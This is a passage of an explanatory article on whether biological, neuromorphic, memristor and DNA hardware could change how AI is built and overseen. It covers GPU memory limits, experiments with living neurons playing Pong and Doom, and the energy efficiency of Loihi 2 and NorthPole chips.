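# Whether biological and neuromorphic hardware could change how AI is built and monitored

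## What are the alternatives to ordinary AI chips?

Nearly all artificial intelligence runs on digital silicon chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), which do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. The physical material that carries out a computation is called its substrate, and digital silicon is only one option. Researchers also compute with living nerve cells, silicon circuits that copy features of the brain, tiny circuit elements whose resistance changes with use, and DNA reacting in a test tube. The effect of switching to any of these depends on what a GPU does when it runs a neural network and what it uses energy for.

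### How a GPU runs a neural network

A neural network consists of many simple units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (an adjustable number that sets how strongly that input counts), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For example, a neuron with inputs 1, 0.5 and 2 and weights 0.4, −0.6 and 0.3 gets the products 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7. A common choice of function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is 0.7.

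According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, this multiply-and-add is the most frequent operation in modern neural networks and counts as two operations. The little neuron therefore needed six FLOPs (floating-point operations), the usual unit for counting AI computation.

Training means setting the weights. Suppose the right answer was 1, so the output fell short by 0.3. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that weight multiplied. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.43, −0.585 and 0.36, and the same inputs now give about 0.86. Training a large model repeats this kind of correction for billions of weights, over an enormous number of examples. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs with the weights fixed. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model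 Inference Hardware* that training takes weeks, while inference has to answer within seconds.

Real networks arrange neurons in layers, and the weights of a layer form a table, or matrix. In *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, which take up about 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each. One pass through the layer takes about 8.4 million FLOPs.

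Those two figures are nearly equal, which is a problem because the weights sit in memory chips next to the processor and have to travel to it before it can use them. A single input passing through this layer requires about one operation per byte fetched. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 298 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive, so more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity stands idle. The usual remedy is batching, which means fetching a weight once and applying it to many inputs. NVIDIA calculates that a batch of 512 inputs requires 315 operations per byte for the same layer, which makes arithmetic the limit again.

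Batching works less well when a language model writes text. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, every token needs another pass through the weights, and users will not wait for a large batch to fill. Ma and Patterson conclude that memory limits this stage and that hardware trends make the problem worse, since the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. NVIDIA lists its 2026 Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops at four-bit precision and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or roughly 2,300 operations per byte. Much of the increase over the H100 comes from storing numbers in fewer bits, since a four-bit weight takes half a byte instead of two bytes. Even so, Rubin has to apply each weight to about 570 inputs to stay busy, compared with about 300 for the H100.

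Moving data also uses energy. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of the energy that language models use, assigns 0.70 picojoules to one operation on NVIDIA's older A100 and about 105 picojoules to each byte fetched from memory. Fetching a two-byte weight therefore takes about 150 times as much energy as the multiply-and-add that uses it. If one fetch serves a batch of 150 inputs, the fetch and the arithmetic use about the same amount of energy. An alternative chip can therefore seem far more efficient when compared with a GPU serving one user than with a GPU serving hundreds.

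The amount of electricity data centres use explains the interest in alternatives to ordinary AI chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use around 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025.

### Four other substrates

In a brain, each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, both stores the connection strength and applies it, so the weights don't have to be moved. Much of the research on other substrates tries to achieve the same effect, using a wide range of materials. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks that compute with media including light, elastic structures and pressurised fluid. The four groups below are inspired by the brain or by chemistry.

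The most literal approach uses living neurons. Cultured nerve cells sit on an electrode array, a grid of tiny contacts that stimulates them and records their electrical activity. The cells may form a thin layer or an organoid, a small ball of tissue grown from stem cells. Neurons signal by spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond, and are silent most of the time. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement as a loop. A computer turns the input into a pattern of stimulation, the cells respond, the array records their spikes, and the computer translates the spikes into an action, such as moving the paddle in a video game. The computer then feeds the outcome back to the cells as new stimulation. The weights are the strengths of the synapses, which nobody sets directly. They change through the cells' own activity,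 a process called plasticity. Cortical Labs sells one such machine, the CL1, and the Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids over the internet. In the year FinalSpark's service opened, Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* described organoids of 10,000 neurons with eight electrodes each and an average life of around 100 days.

Neuromorphic chips are still made of silicon but borrow features of the brain's design. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) describes small blocks of memory spread across the chip, each close to the circuits that use it. In a conventional layout, the two are millimetres or centimetres apart. Many neuromorphic chips also signal by spikes. On such a chip, the three-input neuron from above keeps a running total. When a spike arrives on one input, the neuron adds that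 input's weight to the total, and once the total passes a threshold, it fires a spike and starts again. An input that receives no spikes uses very little energy. Intel's Loihi 2 uses spikes, while IBM's NorthPole places memory beside computation but doesn't use spikes. It is less clear which neuromorphic chips are commercially available. Schottlender and colleagues list Intel's Loihi as available, while Katti and colleagues describe only SpiNNaker2, from SpiNNcloud Systems, that way.

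"Neural-network chip" can mean two things. One is a chip that speeds up ordinary neural networks by doing their multiply-and-adds very fast, such as a GPU or one of Google's Tensor Processing Units. Its circuits are not brain-like. The other is a chip whose circuits imitate neurons. The word "neuromorphic" is ambiguous in the same way. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) calls it "a nebulous term" that industry, at its broadest, applies to many if not all of the accelerators on the market, while academics keep it for hardware that models processes in brains. The definition in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, is somewhere between the two and covers brain-inspired design of both hardware and algorithms for running artificial neural networks efficiently. The difference matters in practice because accelerators run existing models with mature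 software, whereas spiking networks, according to Katti and colleagues, remain hard to train and to program.

Molecular circuit elements would shrink the stored weight to a single component. The key device is the memristor, a circuit element whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before, so that it holds a value even with the power off. Engineers place memristors at the crossings of a grid of wires and apply the inputs as voltages *V* on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is the voltage times its conductance *G*, the inverse of resistance. Currents that flow into the same column add up, so column *j* delivers

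*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ*G*ᵢⱼ

which is the neuron's weighted sum, in one step and without moving any weight. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers build a weight like −0.6 from two memristors and take the difference, say 0.1 minus 0.7. Most memristors so far use solids such as metal oxides. Switching molecules would do the same job with a layer of molecules between two contacts, and that work is at an earlier stage. Fischer and colleagues consider memristor-type grids the most "engineering-ready" of the substrates they survey, though the conductances vary and drift, and the converters between analogue currents and digital numbers eat up part of the saving.

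Chemical reactions in solution can compute without wires. In the main technique, strand displacement, a loose DNA strand attaches to a short exposed stretch of a paired strand and pushes off the old partner base by base. The freed strand can then start the next reaction. Strand concentration represents the signal, and the amount of intermediate "gate" molecules sets the weight. Chemists can make a ReLU by adding strands that absorb the signal, so that output appears only when the input exceeds what those strands can absorb. DNA networks of this type have classified simplified images of handwritten digits, but they are very slow.

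| Substrate | What carries the signal | What stores the weights | Typical time of one step | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Digital electronic signals | Separate memory chips | About a nanosecond | Mass production |
| Living neurons | Spikes | Synapse strengths | 1–100 milliseconds | Research devices for sale or rent |
| Neuromorphic silicon | Digital signals, often spikes | Memory beside the circuits | Under a microsecond to a millisecond, by design | Research chips, a few products |
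| Memristors and switching molecules | Electric current | Conductance of each element | A nanosecond to a microsecond (memristors) | Laboratory grids; switching molecules earlier |
| DNA reactions | Concentrations of strands | Amounts of gate molecules | Minutes to hours | Test-tube demonstrations |

Except in the neuromorphic silicon row, the times follow Fischer and colleagues, who give their figures as orders of magnitude, not engineering limits. A "step" means something different in each row. An A100 completes up to about 110,000 multiply-and-adds in one clock tick, and a microlitre of DNA solution can hold trillions of molecules reacting in parallel. The column therefore shows how long a result takes, but gives little indication of how much work is done in that time.

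### Training only the readout

Setting millions of weights is routine on a GPU but laborious or even impossible in a dish of cells or a beaker, so many experiments use reservoir computing instead. The experimenter feeds the input into a fixed, complicated physical system (the reservoir), measures its response at many points, and trains only a readout, a set of weights that combines the measurements into an answer. Linear regression finds those weights in a single calculation.

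A small example shows why this can work. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs gets all four cases right. But if the reservoir contains a reaction whose rate depends on the product of the inputs, the readout can add the inputs and subtract twice their product, which gives the right answer in every case. The reaction does the multiplication, so nobody has to program it. Fischer and colleagues cite even a bucket of water and a soft robot's body as reservoirs.

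Nobody has tuned the inside of the reservoir to the task, so it may have to be much larger than a fully trained network to reach the same accuracy. An ordinary computer usually does the readout, so researchers can learn little about the reservoir from an experiment unless the same readout does worse on the raw inputs. In living tissue, plasticity also keeps changing the reservoir, so a readout that fits the culture today may fit it less well later.

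### What builders and overseers get from digital hardware

People who build or oversee digital AI depend on being able to copy a model exactly, count its operations and read its weights. Digital hardware makes all three possible.

A trained digital model is a file of numbers that any number of suitable chips can load. The weights stay frozen during inference, so the model doesn't change over time. A company can therefore train a model once and serve millions of people, and an outside evaluator can test one copy and apply the findings to the others. Neuromorphic silicon mostly keeps this advantage, because developers usually train the model on GPUs and then load it onto the chip. Memristor grids keep less of it, since engineers typically have to calibrate the model to each grid. Organoids don't have it, because no two share the same structure or wiring and there is no file to load from one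 into another.

A developer can estimate the number of operations in a digital model's training run before it starts, using only the model's design. For example, passing a batch of *B* examples through a layer with *D* inputs and *F* outputs takes about 2*BDF* FLOPs. Regulators rely on such estimates when they set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Spikes can be counted too, but a spike is not a multiplication, and there is no obvious unit to count in a test tube of DNA settling towards equilibrium.

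Fischer and colleagues describe the weights in a digital system as "explicit variables updated by an external algorithm". An inspector with access can read every weight, alter some, run the model again and restore the original. Even with all of these billions of numbers, the inspector is a long way from understanding the model. A researcher with eight electrodes on an organoid of 10,000 neurons has less to work with, because the electrodes record only a small fraction of its activity and the researcher has to infer the synapse strengths from how the cells respond.

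## What can living neurons on a chip learn to do?

Cultured neurons have returned the ball in a simplified game of Pong, helped software identify voices and Braille letters, and steered a simulated agent towards food. Most of the gains are small, and in several experiments ordinary software was learning alongside the cells. How much the neurons contributed depends on the set-up.

### The machines

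Cortical Labs' CL1 is a box containing a thin layer of human neurons, grown from stem cells on a glass chip. The chip has 64 electrodes spread over about 8 square millimetres, and 60 of them can exchange signals with the cells. The box also contains a life-support system, which Cortical Labs says can keep a culture alive for up to six months. The box draws about 23 watts. Customers can buy a CL1 or rent time on machines in Melbourne over the internet.

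Published neuron counts for the CL1 differ fourfold. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* gives 200,000, while Discover's *Brain Cells on a Computer Chip Offer Advanced Medical Treatments* and Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues' *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) give 800,000. Hon Weng Chong, who founded Cortical Labs, told Michael Frazis in the interview *Living computers* (2026) that the company used close to 800,000 neurons in its early Pong work and now typically grows about 200,000, because smaller cultures are cheaper and easier to reproduce. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues also put 200,000 neurons on each chip that mixed two cell types. For a present-day CL1, 200,000 is therefore the better figure, though it counts the cells placed on the chip, not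 those that survive and connect. At that count, each working electrode has to serve more than 3,000 neurons.

Timing matters because a synapse can strengthen or weaken depending on which of its two neurons fired first, when both fire within a few milliseconds of each other. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that connects a program to the cells. The software can read spikes and respond up to 25,000 times a second, and a pulse starts 80 to 120 microseconds after the program sends the command. Some earlier systems written entirely in Python took more than 60 milliseconds. Hogan and colleagues promise that the machine will deliver identical pulses every time, but explicitly not that the neurons will respond identically.

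FinalSpark's organoid service, the Neuroplatform, has about 1,250 neurons per electrode, fewer than the CL1 has. But an organoid is a ball, so much of its tissue lies away from any electrode.

Closed loops between neurons and computers predate both companies. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, traces them to Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004, Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated F-22.

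### One turn of the loop

Zhou and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a chain of three functions:

*y*ₜ = *d*(*b*ₜ(*e*(*x*ₜ)))

Here *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *e* is the encoder that turns it into electrical pulses, *b*ₜ is what the biological network does with those pulses, and *d* is the decoder that turns the network's spikes into the action *y*ₜ. Feedback changes *b*ₜ into *b*ₜ₊₁, while the encoder and decoder stay fixed during a run.

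Their own task shows what each function does. An agent searches a 6 by 6 grid for food by stepping forward, turning left or turning right. Its only input is a crude smell sensor, which reads −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind.

The encoder converts this reading into a pulse frequency:

*F*(*x*) = *F*min + (*F*max − *F*min)(*x* + 1)/2

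With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, the three readings become 4, 22 and 40. Electrodes in the middle of the chip all deliver the same pulses, so only the pulse frequency carries information.

The cells near those electrodes fire, and activity spreads through the synapses to three regions further out. Each region stands for one action. The decoder counts the spikes in each region and picks the action whose region is most active relative to its own resting activity.

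Each turn ends with feedback. If the move earned a positive reward, the machine delivers five regular bursts at 100 pulses a second. If it didn't, the machine stimulates randomly chosen electrodes at irregular intervals. Feedback lasts twice as long as the step before it. With the best settings, a complete turn takes 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 moves take 15 to 30 minutes.

The method of training a culture with irregular pulses comes from the earlier Pong work, which drew on the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that biological systems act to keep their inputs predictable, so a network should drift away from behaviour that triggers random stimulation. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, an essay on the blog Cognitive Wonderland, explains the learning more simply. Plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that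 repeatedly fire together. Random pulses provide no stable pattern to strengthen, so the network keeps changing until it settles on activity that brings regular input. Chong admits that the free energy principle has gaps. A system that only avoided surprise would stay in a dark, silent room forever, but animals don't do this.

Whichever explanation is right, an experimenter can credit the cells with learning only if the encoder and decoder are fixed. If the agent gets better at finding food and only *b* could change, the change happened in the dish. But the experimenter can't tell from better scores where the learning took place if software also adjusts *e* or *d*.

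### Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used fixed input and output mappings to connect neurons to a simulated game of Pong. They grew mouse or human neurons on a dense electrode array and used eight electrodes for input. The choice of electrode encoded one coordinate of the ball's position, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, encoded the other. Activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

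Rallies by cultures of both mouse and human neurons were longer in the 15 minutes after the first 5 minutes of play than in those first 5. Rallies did not get longer in any of the three controls: arrays filled with liquid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by noise. In the later period, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than all three controls.

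A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the feedback. One group of cultures got the usual feedback, and a second got silence of the same length instead of the stimulation. For a third, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the first group improved within a session. This is the best evidence in the study, because all three groups received information about the ball and only the consequences of their play differed. However, the first group's scores didn't rise from one day to the next over the three days of testing.

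The improvement is small. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* estimates from the published charts that the average rally rose from 0.7 to 0.9 hits before learning to 1.0 to 1.1 after it. If the paddle returns each ball with probability *p*, the average rally is *p*/(1 − *p*) hits, so a rise from 0.8 to 1.1 hits means *p* rose from about 44 to about 52 per cent. The essay also points out that the task is easy. The paddle should move up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, a rule that a programmer could write in one line.

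Two details weaken the result further. The human cultures started out worse than the liquid-only arrays and the noise-driven paddle, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start. The significance tests also treat sessions as independent observations, although the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures. Counting each culture once could not produce a p-value as small as the published one (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹). The controls still make the direction of the effect believable, but the result is less certain than the published statistics suggest.

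Cortical Labs has also used the Pong cultures to argue that neurons learn from fewer examples than software does. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares them with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, and Chong says the neurons need up to 5,000 times less data in some cases. That ratio depends heavily on the skill level at which the two are compared. These cultures were still hitting the ball about once per rally, a level that a fast learner can reach early but that is well below strong play.

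### Organoids and trained software

Experiments with organoids have tended to rely more on software. Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023), in *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, used an organoid as the reservoir in reservoir computing. They turned recordings of eight men speaking Japanese vowels into patterns of pulses and trained a software readout to name the speaker from the organoid's activity. News reports called this speech recognition, but the task was to identify speakers, not words. Accuracy rose from about 51 to about 78 per cent over two days, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing, and a drug that blocks plasticity prevented the rise. This suggests that changes in the tissue contributed to the improvement.

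In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. They used mouse cells, according to Smithsonian magazine. The reported success rate was 4.5 per cent under random training, where the training pulses were unrelated to performance, and 46 per cent under adaptive training, where an algorithm chose the pulses based on the organoid's recent results. Both groups received stimulation, so stimulation alone can't explain the tenfold difference.

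The algorithm found by trial and error which pulses improved the organoid's play, so it may account for much of the improvement, though the organoid also had to change in response. A commenter on the Cognitive Wonderland essay who works in the industry considers this design better than the one used for Pong because it separates training from playing. Feedback pulses can't move the paddle or cart if they arrive while the game is stopped. The commenter also praises the researchers for mapping the most active cells and their connections before choosing electrodes.

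In the Neuroplatform's main result so far, researchers at the University of Bristol, led by Benjamin Ward-Cherrier, pressed a touch sensor onto Braille letters, converted its output into pulses on eight electrodes and recorded the spikes that followed. FinalSpark's *First Publication from a Neuroplatform User* (2025) reports that 61 per cent of letters were classified correctly with one organoid and 83 per cent with three combined. FinalSpark doesn't say how many letters there were, what software classified them or how well the same software would do on the sensor's own output, and it describes no feedback to the organoids. The result shows that different letters produced reliably different spikes, which a classifier needs, but an object that can't learn would pass the same test if its responses also varied by letter.

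### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. Sean Cole, a computer science student at the University of Sussex, built the system with the company's tools. The character wandered through corridors, met enemies, fired, and often died. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs compared its play to a beginner's.

Doom is too complicated for a hand-written encoder like the one used in Pong, so Cole trained an encoder instead. In Cole's *doom-neuron*, this encoder is a neural network that takes the game as input and sets which electrodes to stimulate, how often and how strongly. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the network to increase the score. A decoder then multiplies the cells' spikes by weights to select an action, and by default training adjusts those weights too. The encoder, decoder and PPO all run on ordinary chips.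 Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes a comment in Cole's code that the CL1 "performs NO computation", meaning that the device only delivers pulses to the cells and returns their spikes.

Either trained part could have learned the game. Buntz worries most about the decoder, and quotes Cole's remark that it "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it starts choosing actions on its own. In Cole's notes, that remark is about an optional, more powerful decoder. The video used a simple one with no constant term, so if no spikes arrive, it has no input on which to base an action. Cole reports that learning disappeared when the program replaced the spikes with random numbers or zeros, but gives no figures.

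The encoder is harder to rule out. Suppose the cells learned nothing and merely passed signals along, so that pulses on one electrode usually caused spikes in one region. The encoder could still learn which electrodes make the character turn or shoot, and play Doom using the dish as a controller. Random or missing spikes would break that controller too, and the score would collapse as Cole describes. The Cognitive Wonderland essay suggests that this is roughly what happened, and that the algorithm might have played better with direct control of the buttons.

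Cole answers that the score kept improving after he froze the encoder. That is the right kind of test, but he doesn't say how much it improved or whether he also froze the decoder. The natural next step would be to freeze both, keep giving the cells feedback and see whether the score still rises.

Buntz ran the code 601 times on the simulator that Cortical Labs supplies for testing programs, without any living cells. In the 451 runs on an NVIDIA H100, 27 per cent of episodes passed a modest score with the simulated signal intact, compared with 7 per cent when noise replaced it and 8 per cent when it was removed. Buntz concludes that the decoder isn't simply ignoring its input, but the runs are useful because they show that this gap can appear without neurons. A similar gap on a real CL1 would therefore be poor evidence that neurons had learned anything. The scores also varied widely with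 the random starting point, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Steve Furber, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, raised a more basic puzzle, according to Smithsonian magazine. He said nobody can explain how the cells would know what they are supposed to do in the game.

### A search through 1,296 settings

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, went back to a fixed encoder and decoder and a much simpler task, the food search described above. Their experiment is by far the largest of its kind, with 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of play.

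To find the best way to stimulate the cells, one experiment tested 1,296 combinations of lowest and highest pulse frequency, pulse strength and width, and two measures of the game's pace. In the first stage, 16 cultures tried these combinations in short games of 30 moves. The best 64 combinations were then tested on 10 other cultures. Some of these cultures played a single game of 150 moves, and others played five episodes of 30 moves with two minutes' rest in between. Twelve combinations did consistently better than the baselines, and all twelve used the strongest pulses tested.

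For the five-episode games, Zhou and colleagues report how often the cells chose the action that matched the smell. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Correct actions (per cent) | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 per cent | 39 | 33 | 36 | 39 | 53 |
| Best 5 per cent | 37 | 36 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Best 10 per cent | 35 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| Worst 1 per cent | 21 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
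| No cells | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shuffled decoder | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

The headline result is the rise from 39 to 53 per cent in the top row, nearly all of which came in the last episode. The "best 1 per cent" are probably around a dozen individual runs, since 1 per cent of 64 settings would be less than one setting.

For the no-cell control, the researchers played the game on chips that held the liquid but no neurons. Current from the stimulating electrodes might leak through the liquid and register as spikes elsewhere, but this control shows that leakage doesn't produce correct moves. Its scores fall far below 33 per cent, probably because a decoder that receives almost no spikes keeps choosing the same action. The control doesn't test whether living cells that change at random would appear to learn.

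The shuffled decoder uses the same recordings as the top row but assigns the three regions to different actions. There are six ways to match three regions to three actions, including the true one. Zhou and colleagues average the other five and find no upward trend, which they take as evidence that the cells had learned the true mapping. However, this control adds no independent evidence, because its average follows arithmetically from the top row. For any given move, exactly two of the six assignments produce the correct action, so the six scores must add up to 200 per cent. If the true assignment scores 53 per cent, the other five must average 29 per cent, which they do.

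One of the individual shuffles, which swapped left and right but kept forward the same, still gave a rise from 33 to 41 per cent. The change in these cultures was therefore mostly in when they went forward, which Zhou and colleagues also found by looking at the moves themselves.

### Could selection produce the rise?

Picking the best runs afterwards makes any group look good. If every move were a guess, the share of correct actions over 150 moves would vary around 33 per cent with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the luckiest 1 per cent of runs would average roughly 44 per cent. The real top group averaged 40 per cent across its five episodes. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues ranked runs by game score, which tracks correct actions only loosely, but selection could explain the top group's average without any learning.

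Chance explains the slope less well. Lucky guesses would be spread evenly across the five episodes, so the selected group's line would be higher but flat. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce a rise as steep as the one in the top row.

The cultures could also be drifting randomly rather than learning or guessing. Cultures change all the time, and Chong told Frazis that neurons even move around on the chip. If each culture's responses drift in no particular direction, some will move towards the correct mapping and others away from it. Ranking the runs by total score would then put those with rising scores at the top and those with falling scores at the bottom. The table contains both patterns. Zhou and colleagues interpret the falling scores in the worst group as adaptation unrelated to the task, which implies that undirected change of this size occurs. They also find that the best and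 worst groups differ significantly in slope, but ranking randomly drifting cultures by total score would produce that difference too.

Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, show how strongly stimulation can change tissue without a task. They gave two organoids pulses on five days over a week and left a third unstimulated until the last day. On that day, the third responded across about 93 per cent of the array and the other two across about 10 per cent. The sample was tiny and used organoids rather than flat cultures, but an experimenter who saw only a change in response after days of pulses could easily mistake it for learning.

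Zhou and colleagues have a reasonable reply to part of this. They chose the 64 settings on one set of cultures and report that learning appeared again in another, which makes it unlikely that the settings merely suited a few unusual dishes. But they then selected the best runs from the second set too. The rise also shrinks as the group widens, from 13.5 points in the best 1 per cent to 7 in the best 5 per cent and 6.5 in the best 10 per cent. Either real differences between settings or selection would cause this. The average slope over all second-stage runs could separate the two explanations, as could a new experiment that fixes the twelve best settings in advance and counts every run. The published slopes cover only the best and worst groups.

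### The software rival

Zhou and colleagues also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning program. With the same number of moves, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the best DQN runs in the 150-move game and 1.25 times as much over five episodes. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' scores. With up to 1,000 episodes instead of five, it reached about 0.75 of the maximum score.

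The researchers searched about 9,500 settings to tune the program, but they restricted it to learning from each move once, while DQNs normally store their experiences and reuse them many times. The cells beat it when it had barely started learning. The researchers also left out simpler methods such as lookup tables, arguing that these don't capture the kind of learning that interests them. But this task doesn't need a general-purpose learner like a DQN. A table would need only nine entries, one for each combination of three smells and three actions, and a program that fills them in should learn very fast.

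### Which pulses work best

In a July 2026 study, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology rented a CL1 over the internet to test which code gets information into the cells most effectively. They shrank images of handwritten zeros and ones to 4 by 4 pixels and gave each pixel its own electrode. They then expressed a pixel's brightness as a pulse rate, the gap between pulses in a short burst, the delay before the first pulse, or a shift relative to a regular rhythm.

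In the first phase of the experiment, the culture received images without feedback, and the researchers trained a decoder on its responses. In the second, they froze the decoder and gave the culture feedback after each answer. A 1,000-image session took about three hours. Bursts were the most accurate code, at 91.9 per cent in the first phase and 95.6 per cent in the second. The other codes scored between 67 and 86 per cent in the first phase and fell to between 51 and 63 per cent once feedback began, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

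Learning could account for at most 3.7 points of the 95.6 per cent score, because the culture reached the rest before it received any feedback. The 3.7-point gain comes from the best of 55 sessions with the burst code, while each of the other codes had between one and ten sessions and so fewer chances of a good result. All the sessions used the same culture. Zeros and ones are also easy to separate even at 16 pixels, because a one fills the middle of the image and a zero leaves it empty, and the study does not report a score for a decoder that works directly on the pixels.

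The choice of electrodes also mattered, though less than the code. With bursts, sessions that used drifting or overactive electrodes reached no more than 83.3 per cent accuracy, and feedback lowered their scores. When the researchers increased the number of digits from two to four, accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

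## How much faster or more efficient are neuromorphic silicon chips?

Researchers can compare a language model running on a neuromorphic chip with a similar one running on a GPU, which they can't do with a dish of neurons. The results still vary widely. In one experiment, IBM's NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an NVIDIA H100 serving one request, but only 2.2 times as many as a smaller NVIDIA GPU, the L4, serving 64. Most published figures for neuromorphic silicon depend on choices like which GPU to use and how many requests to give it. The choices that matter differ between NorthPole and Intel's Loihi 2 because the two chips save energy in different ways.

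### Loihi 2: computing only when something arrives

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 120 small processors called neuro-cores. Each core has its own memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons.

The network runs in time steps. When a neuron fires, its core sends a message to the cores that hold the neurons it connects to. Each receiving core looks up the connection's weight in its own memory and updates the target neuron's running total, and a short program determines whether that neuron fires too. A silent neuron sends no message, so the receiving cores do no memory reads or arithmetic for it. The next step begins once every core has finished.

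Users can write their own neuron programs for Loihi 2, and a message between neurons can be a number of up to 32 bits instead of a bare spike. The chip can therefore also run networks that aren't spiking networks in the usual sense.

Loihi chips can also learn while they run, updating the weights stored in each core with rules similar to the plasticity of living neurons. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that this makes such chips harder to audit. Learning on the chip has little bearing on the efficiency figures for large networks below, because those networks have fixed weights.

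### NorthPole: keeping every weight on the chip

NorthPole does not use spikes and runs conventional neural networks. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with 256 cores in a grid and 192 megabytes of memory spread among them. A host computer loads the weights into this memory before the model runs, and they stay there. The arithmetic circuits can read the memory at 13 terabytes per second. Sixteen NorthPole chips together reach about 208 terabytes per second, more than nine times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin GPU.

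The drawback is that 192 megabytes is very little memory, so the IBM team needed 16 chips, each on its own card, to run a language model with 3 billion parameters. Fourteen cards held one layer each, and the other two held the output layer. For each token, the cards run in order. Each computes its layer and sends a short list of numbers to the next card, so the weights never move between cards. When the last card finishes, the host picks the next token and sends it to the first card.

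With only one user, most of the cards would be idle, because the model can't start on that user's next token until the current one has gone through the whole chain of cards. The IBM team therefore ran 28 requests at once, in 14 pairs, with each pair at a different point in the chain.

Memory limits how many users a card can serve at once. Based on the model's published dimensions, one layer has about 218 million weights, which take up 109 megabytes at four bits each. The card also stores a record of each ongoing conversation, called the key-value cache. For a conversation of 2,048 tokens, this cache takes about 2 megabytes per user per layer, or 59 megabytes for 28 users. Together, the weights and cache use 168 of the card's 192 megabytes, which leaves little room for more users or longer conversations.

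NorthPole still reads each weight out of memory, though only over a very short distance. Analog in-memory chips, such as the memristor grids described earlier, would not need to read the weights out at all.

### When do spikes save energy?

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each with a value from 0 to 5. A conventional network can send each value as a three-bit number, while a spiking network can send it as zero to five spikes over five time steps. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of networks matched this way, so that neither can represent more than the other.

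Spikes are expensive to send, because each one travels as a separate message with its own routing information. Yan and colleagues use 3 picojoules per bit for spikes, a figure reported for the first Loihi chip, and 0.25 picojoules per bit for a steady stream of ordinary numbers. If *r* is the spike rate, the share of possible spikes that actually occur, then delivering the inputs costs:

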